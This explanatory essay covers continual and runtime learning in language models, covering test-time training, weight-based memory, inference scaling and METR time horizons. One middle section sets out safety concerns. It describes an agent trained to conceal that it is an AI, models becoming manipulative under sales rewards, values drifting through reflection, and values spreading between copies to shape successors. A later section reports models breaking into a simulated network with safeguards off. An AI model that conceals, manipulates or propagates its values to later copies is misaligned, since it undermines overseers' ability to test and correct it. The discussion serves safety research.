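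A run costs about $500. For one chip program, the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds and TTT-Discover's took 1,161. With frozen weights and the same 25,600 attempts, the same model's best program took 5,390, so nearly all the improvement came from learning. Learning mattered less on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where the aim is to lower an upper bound. TTT-Discover cut the record from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but the frozen model also beat the old record, with 0.380906. On three other tasks, TTT-Discover equalled the best known circle packings, fell just short of the record on an inequality, and did not beat the top human entry for another chip program.

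The score measures only speed or the tightness of a bound. The organisers of the chip competition noted that the winning program stores some numbers at low precision, which the rules allowed but which might cause errors in full-scale use. This example is harmless, and careful human programmers make similar choices, but the same method would optimise just as hard for a score that omitted something important.

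TTT-Discover tries to improve a model only on the problem it is working on. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) changes even less. It trains only a small model that suggests high-level improvements, and leaves the much larger model that writes the solutions unchanged.

### A memory made of weights

Another approach builds the changing weights into the model's design. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a small neural network that serves as a memory and keeps learning while the model reads. Fixed layers turn each piece of text into a key and a value, and the memory learns to produce the value when it receives the key. The gradient of its error measures how surprising the text is, and more surprising text changes the memory more.

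Suppose the memory has a single weight, which is now 3, and the text pairs the key 1 with the value 5, the new price of a crate. The squared error is 4 and its slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.25 the weight rises from 3 to 4. If the same pair appears again, the slope is −2, which adds 0.5. The design also carries over part of the previous change, so that the memory keeps learning just after a surprise. Carrying over half of the previous change adds another 0.5, which brings the weight to 5. A forgetting gate shrinks old contents to make room. If it had shrunk the original weight by 10%, the first update would have given 3.7 instead of 4.

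Developers train the rules for how strongly Titans learns, carries over and forgets, and those rules stay fixed in use. In tests with models of up to 760 million weights, Titans did better than transformers with the same context window and could handle inputs of more than two million tokens. But *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the results hard to reproduce. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a similar memory, prefers the term "test time memorization" because typically no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. Titans therefore extends how much a model can keep in memory, but doesn't let it build up expertise over months.

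### Catastrophic forgetting

Lasting weight changes are harder because new learning can destroy old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When training on this week's receipts moves the weight in the shop's one-weight network from 3 to 5, the network can no longer price last week's orders correctly. A large network can store both prices, but if developers train it only on new data, the error measure doesn't count mistakes on the old data. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in old examples, changing only some of the weights, or penalising movement away from the original model.

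Some companies already retrain their models often. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning on live use, as often as every five hours. This falls between training and runtime learning. The weights stay fixed while a programmer uses the model, and the company controls each update. But the model learns from people's work, and the company has little time to test each version.

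A model that learns during use can forget its alignment. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a bias or behaviour a developer has removed from a model could return through training during use. An update that rewards only working code does nothing to prevent this.

### How a model's values could change

Pope expects alignment to survive advances made by researchers, who can check their techniques as they go. Changes that arise while a model is in use are harder to check. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes three ways such changes could alter a model's goals.

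Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but they do not choose the tasks a model meets once it is in use. An agent that learns from sales figures may become more manipulative, just as a person whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about time. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. The experiment shows how easily a task can reward concealment, but not that the agent became dishonest elsewhere. Dishonesty could spread to other tasks, because training a model on narrow bad behaviour sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment.

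A model could also revise its values by thinking about them. Subramani and colleagues use Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for replacing many particular values with a simpler one that seems to explain them, as utilitarians do when they reduce morality to welfare. An agent might do this because its goals conflict, its instructions don't cover a situation, or its developers encourage reflection, as Anthropic does. An agent with memory can keep its conclusions after the chat ends.

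The argument is weakest where it moves from reflecting on methods to reflecting on ultimate goals. An agent has to ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, but it may never ask whether its instructions are worth following. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers disagree with them about this. Reflection could also improve a model's values or make them more stable, as Anthropic hopes.

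Finally, values could spread between copies of a model through shared notes or weight updates. Chatbots with a particular persona have done something similar indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts that would bring out the same persona in other chats. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that values are especially likely to spread if they give a model a reason to influence its successors. Even if such values rarely arise, they could become common, because agents that never try to shape later copies lack this advantage. Mallen thinks most values of this kind are dangerous.

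These arguments rest on mechanism and analogy, not experimental results. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* recommends, among other projects, experiments on realistic changes of goals, for instance with models that researchers have deliberately given conflicting goals. The experiments by Kaneko and Baldwin and by Yuksekgonul and colleagues support only the first step, that runtime learning optimizes for whatever score it is given. They do not measure how far it displaces what a model had already learned about honesty or obedience. The series expresses cautious optimism that training a model's character will become robust enough to resist much of this pressure. It discusses repeating a small amount of such training every day before the updated model goes back to work.

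### Testing and limiting the changes

Developers can now run a model through thousands of test scenarios before release and expect the results to apply to the model people use. Those results become a less reliable guide if the model keeps learning. A company with ten thousand customers might soon have ten thousand different systems, each with months of its own memories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers giving models artificial memories for testing, but these would lack the long chains of cause and effect that build up in real work. Retesting during use would be more reliable but cost far more.

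Withholding dangerous material from the training data would also give less protection, because an agent could learn it after training. A filter could check what the agent reads, but an attacker could supply the material in small pieces that each look harmless.

Subramani and colleagues therefore want updates that people can read and that cannot take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. By those standards, the methods differ a good deal:

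| Method | Can people read what the model learned? | What limits the change? |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The input, yes | The context window and the end of the conversation |
| Stored notes | Yes | Only the limits that developers set |
| Titans | Not directly | The size of the memory, and clearing it |
| TTT-Discover | Not directly | A penalty for moving away from the original model, and the end of the run |

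Limiting each update is not enough, because small changes can add up. Kaneko and Baldwin prove, for a simplified model, that one round of learning from scored examples can shift its behaviour only so far, but the proof doesn't limit the total shift over many rounds. Developers would have to measure how far a model has moved from the tested version rather than from the previous day's. Even a short note such as "refuse all refunds" can have a large effect. Readable notes are also easier to copy, which could help bad values spread.

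Even so, the case for readable notes is strong, since people can inspect, correct or delete them. It is less clear that developers will accept the limits. Subramani and colleagues think that notes may be enough for most office work, but that the hardest research may need agents whose weights can change without limit. They consider it plausible that companies would use these agents mostly in-house and release only tested snapshots. If open models without these limits were much more capable, competition could push companies to release their unrestricted agents too.

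Continual learning could also help with alignment. An agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest, and developers could correct a mistake soon after it appeared instead of waiting for the next model. But it is uncertain whether a method that teaches new skills during use would teach better values equally well, because good values rarely produce a signal of success as clear as working code.

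## How much recent progress came at runtime, and is continual learning still missing?

Suppose that a company's old model scores 20% on a test and its new one scores 70%, but the new model also spends more computation on each question. To find out how much of the gain came at runtime, researchers can keep the model the same and change the computation, or keep the computation the same and change the model. These invented scores show why the answer can depend on which they do first:

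| | Low runtime budget | High runtime budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 |
| New model | 40 | 70 |

Giving the old model the high budget adds 10 points, and switching to the new model then adds 40. If the switch comes first, it adds 20, and the high budget then adds 30. Runtime computation therefore accounts for either 10 or 30 of the 50 points, depending on the order. The 20-point difference requires both changes, because the new model gains far more from extra computation than the old one did. Real models behave similarly because reinforcement learning trains them to use long reasoning.

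### Toby Ord's estimates

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had built it from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and read off what it would score if it wrote no more than the older model. He credited any lead at that length to training and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning:

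| Test | Points from training | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier credited longer reasoning with only about half of the gain. They measured the effect of training by switching off Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one.

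Ord changed the model first and the budget second, the order that gives runtime 30 points in the invented example. To test the other order, he would have had to let Sonnet 3.5 write up to 30 times as much. If it had gained little from the extra length, training would have gotten nearly all the credit. Ord writes that reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to use long reasoning productively. His figures are good evidence that most of the gain requires extra computation every time a user asks a question, but not that the ability came from outside training.

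He then asked what would happen as companies did more reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times as much runtime computation raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning thus added about half as many points per tenfold increase, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much of it.

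Companies could afford this at first because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. Going from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concluded that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that more of the remaining progress would come from letting models think for longer.

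### Did companies buy progress with longer runs?

Progress has not slowed since then. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, which is called the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models' horizons have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours now. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating the human times differently changes the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

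A longer horizon could still reflect heavier spending at runtime. Ord divided the cost of running a model by the length of the task in human hours in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). The models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, compared with $120 for a software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the edge of its abilities. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

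Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, February 2026) that larger tasks take more work for people as well as AIs. If a task takes a person ten times as long and an AI ten times as much computation, the AI's cost relative to the person's stays the same. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for cases in which the AI's cost rises relative to the human cost. He suspected that inference scaling explained little of the progress in 2025, apart from some results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

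METR's public data support Greenblatt's argument, though he drew his charts with made-up numbers. Models completed tasks near their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share did not rise as the models improved. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. Ord's method gave higher costs because it divided a budget large enough for unusually long tasks by a shorter horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The 3% figure may be somewhat low, because models probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

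The trend therefore doesn't depend on using ever more computation per run. For any one model, the returns to extra computation also diminish and then level off past a certain number of tokens, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To keep extending the horizon, developers need models whose returns level off later, and so far they have got such models mainly by training new ones.

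### Two results from 2026

Late in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than it intended.

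Of the two models that succeeded, the later one did the same job in less time and for less money. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A bigger runtime budget therefore cannot explain the improvement.

But neither model can have learned during training how to break into this particular network. AISI had not planted a weakness in it. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Training appears to have made them better at investigating, and they used that ability at runtime to find out what they needed.

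OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, looks more like a runtime gain. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours in 2026, or roughly a century of work for one agent. But to learn how much of the result came from runtime rather than from a better model, OpenAI would have to give an older model the same number of agents and hours. If the older agents stalled early, as Z.ai says its earlier models did, most of the credit would go to whatever made the newer ones keep going.

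A smaller task makes the comparison easier. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight working hours to speed up a training script, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. This again favours the model as the source of progress, but METR matched the hours people worked rather than the computation the models used, which may explain some of the gap.

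Learning at runtime can matter too. TTT-Discover showed this by training a model on a chip-programming problem, but solutions to that problem could be scored automatically.

### When runtime work improves training

AI agents also help build their successors. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks they were given, up from 23% in March.

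Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving writing code for running models.

It is harder to tell how much this speeds up progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a set of benchmarks. METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge this well.

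If an agent discovers a better training method while in use, the next model's higher score will look like a gain from training in every comparison described so far, even though the idea came from runtime work. Soares would have less reason to worry about this than about an agent that keeps its discoveries to itself, because developers still train the next model and can apply their alignment methods to it. Pope described this route in 2023 and expected models to remain aligned through it.

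### What might still be missing

The fastest gains have come where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning for that reason. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 have nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

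Companies' own work is also harder for models than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested a more specific cause in June 2025. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, learn from their failures and pick up small improvements as they go. An employer can do little to teach a language model except rewrite its instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once and then writing advice for the next. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do. In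 December 2025 he expected companies to release early forms of continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argue that AI can't get far beyond human knowledge by imitating human data. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the effects of their actions in the world. Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models predict what a person would say but have no goal outside the text, so nothing that happens next can count as evidence that they were wrong. This describes pretraining well but is less true of the agents of 2026, whose developers reward them for programs that run and proofs that pass a check. These agents still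 mostly stop learning from such rewards when training ends.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier at all, because training already gives models broad knowledge and a context window of a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read. He saw making the window longer as an engineering problem, and he thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

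### Can a model with fixed weights keep learning?

If Byrnes is right, longer context windows won't be enough to replace continual learning. In March 2026 he asked readers to imagine a program that learns the video game Breakout through a million changes to its weights. Developers train a second network to imitate it, then freeze the second network's weights. To keep up as the first program improves further, the second would have to work out the effects of all the later weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do that is to make the changes, which means running a learning process rather than imitating one. He concludes that training a model on text written by people cannot teach it to learn over long periods as they do.

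In Byrnes's thought experiment, developers remove all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a language model's training data. They then put several textbooks on the subject in its context window and ask it questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because it can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, and it can't understand that without knowing what a matrix is. A person spends weeks learning this, and each idea changes their brain so that the next page makes more sense. The model has to make sense of the books afresh for every token, in the limited number of steps that its layers allow.

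Critics reply that written reasoning removes this limit. A model can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation and then read that explanation at the start of its next step. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that are especially easy for it to use. Byrnes answers that the model's notes are no different from a textbook, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to it within one step, its own notes can't either.

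The disagreement is about what a model can learn from written notes. When a model multiplies large numbers, it can write down 56 and use it immediately because it already knows what 56 means, but a note that mentions an "eigenvector" doesn't help a reader who lacks the concept. A note can also contain a procedure, such as which numbers to multiply and add, and a model can follow a procedure before it understands the purpose. Whether following procedures could lead it to new ideas is an empirical question. Critics add that AI research may not require ideas as deep as a new branch of mathematics, since models already know the relevant fields from training.

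Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report the nearest test in *Introducing talkie*. Their language model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, so it had no chance to learn a modern programming language in training. They gave a series of such models a few Python functions as examples in context and 100 attempts at each programming problem. The models solved some, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the context included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

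Models with the same design but trained on web text, which includes code, did much better with the same kind of examples. This comparison favours training, and it is clean because it varies the training data while keeping the help at runtime the same. The result also fits Byrnes's prediction that models are poor at using concepts they meet only in context. But the older-text models improved slowly and steadily with scale, and talkie is small by current standards. Its developers also didn't train it to reason at length, so the result doesn't test the critics' main reply.

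The Navier–Stokes result shows that AI agents can reason at length, building on their own intermediate results, to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on how much a system can work out after training. Byrnes could still reply that the agents worked with concepts mathematicians already had, and that they could use proof-checking software to tell when they were right.

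OpenAI's internal figures allow a similar reply. Byrnes expects models to fail most often in unusual private code with many interlocking parts, and OpenAI's agents did badly at writing the code that runs its models, though that task may also be hard to do or to check. But their success rate across all two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. If the lack of human-like continual learning limits how well agents can do such work, OpenAI's agents had not reached that limit by October 2026.
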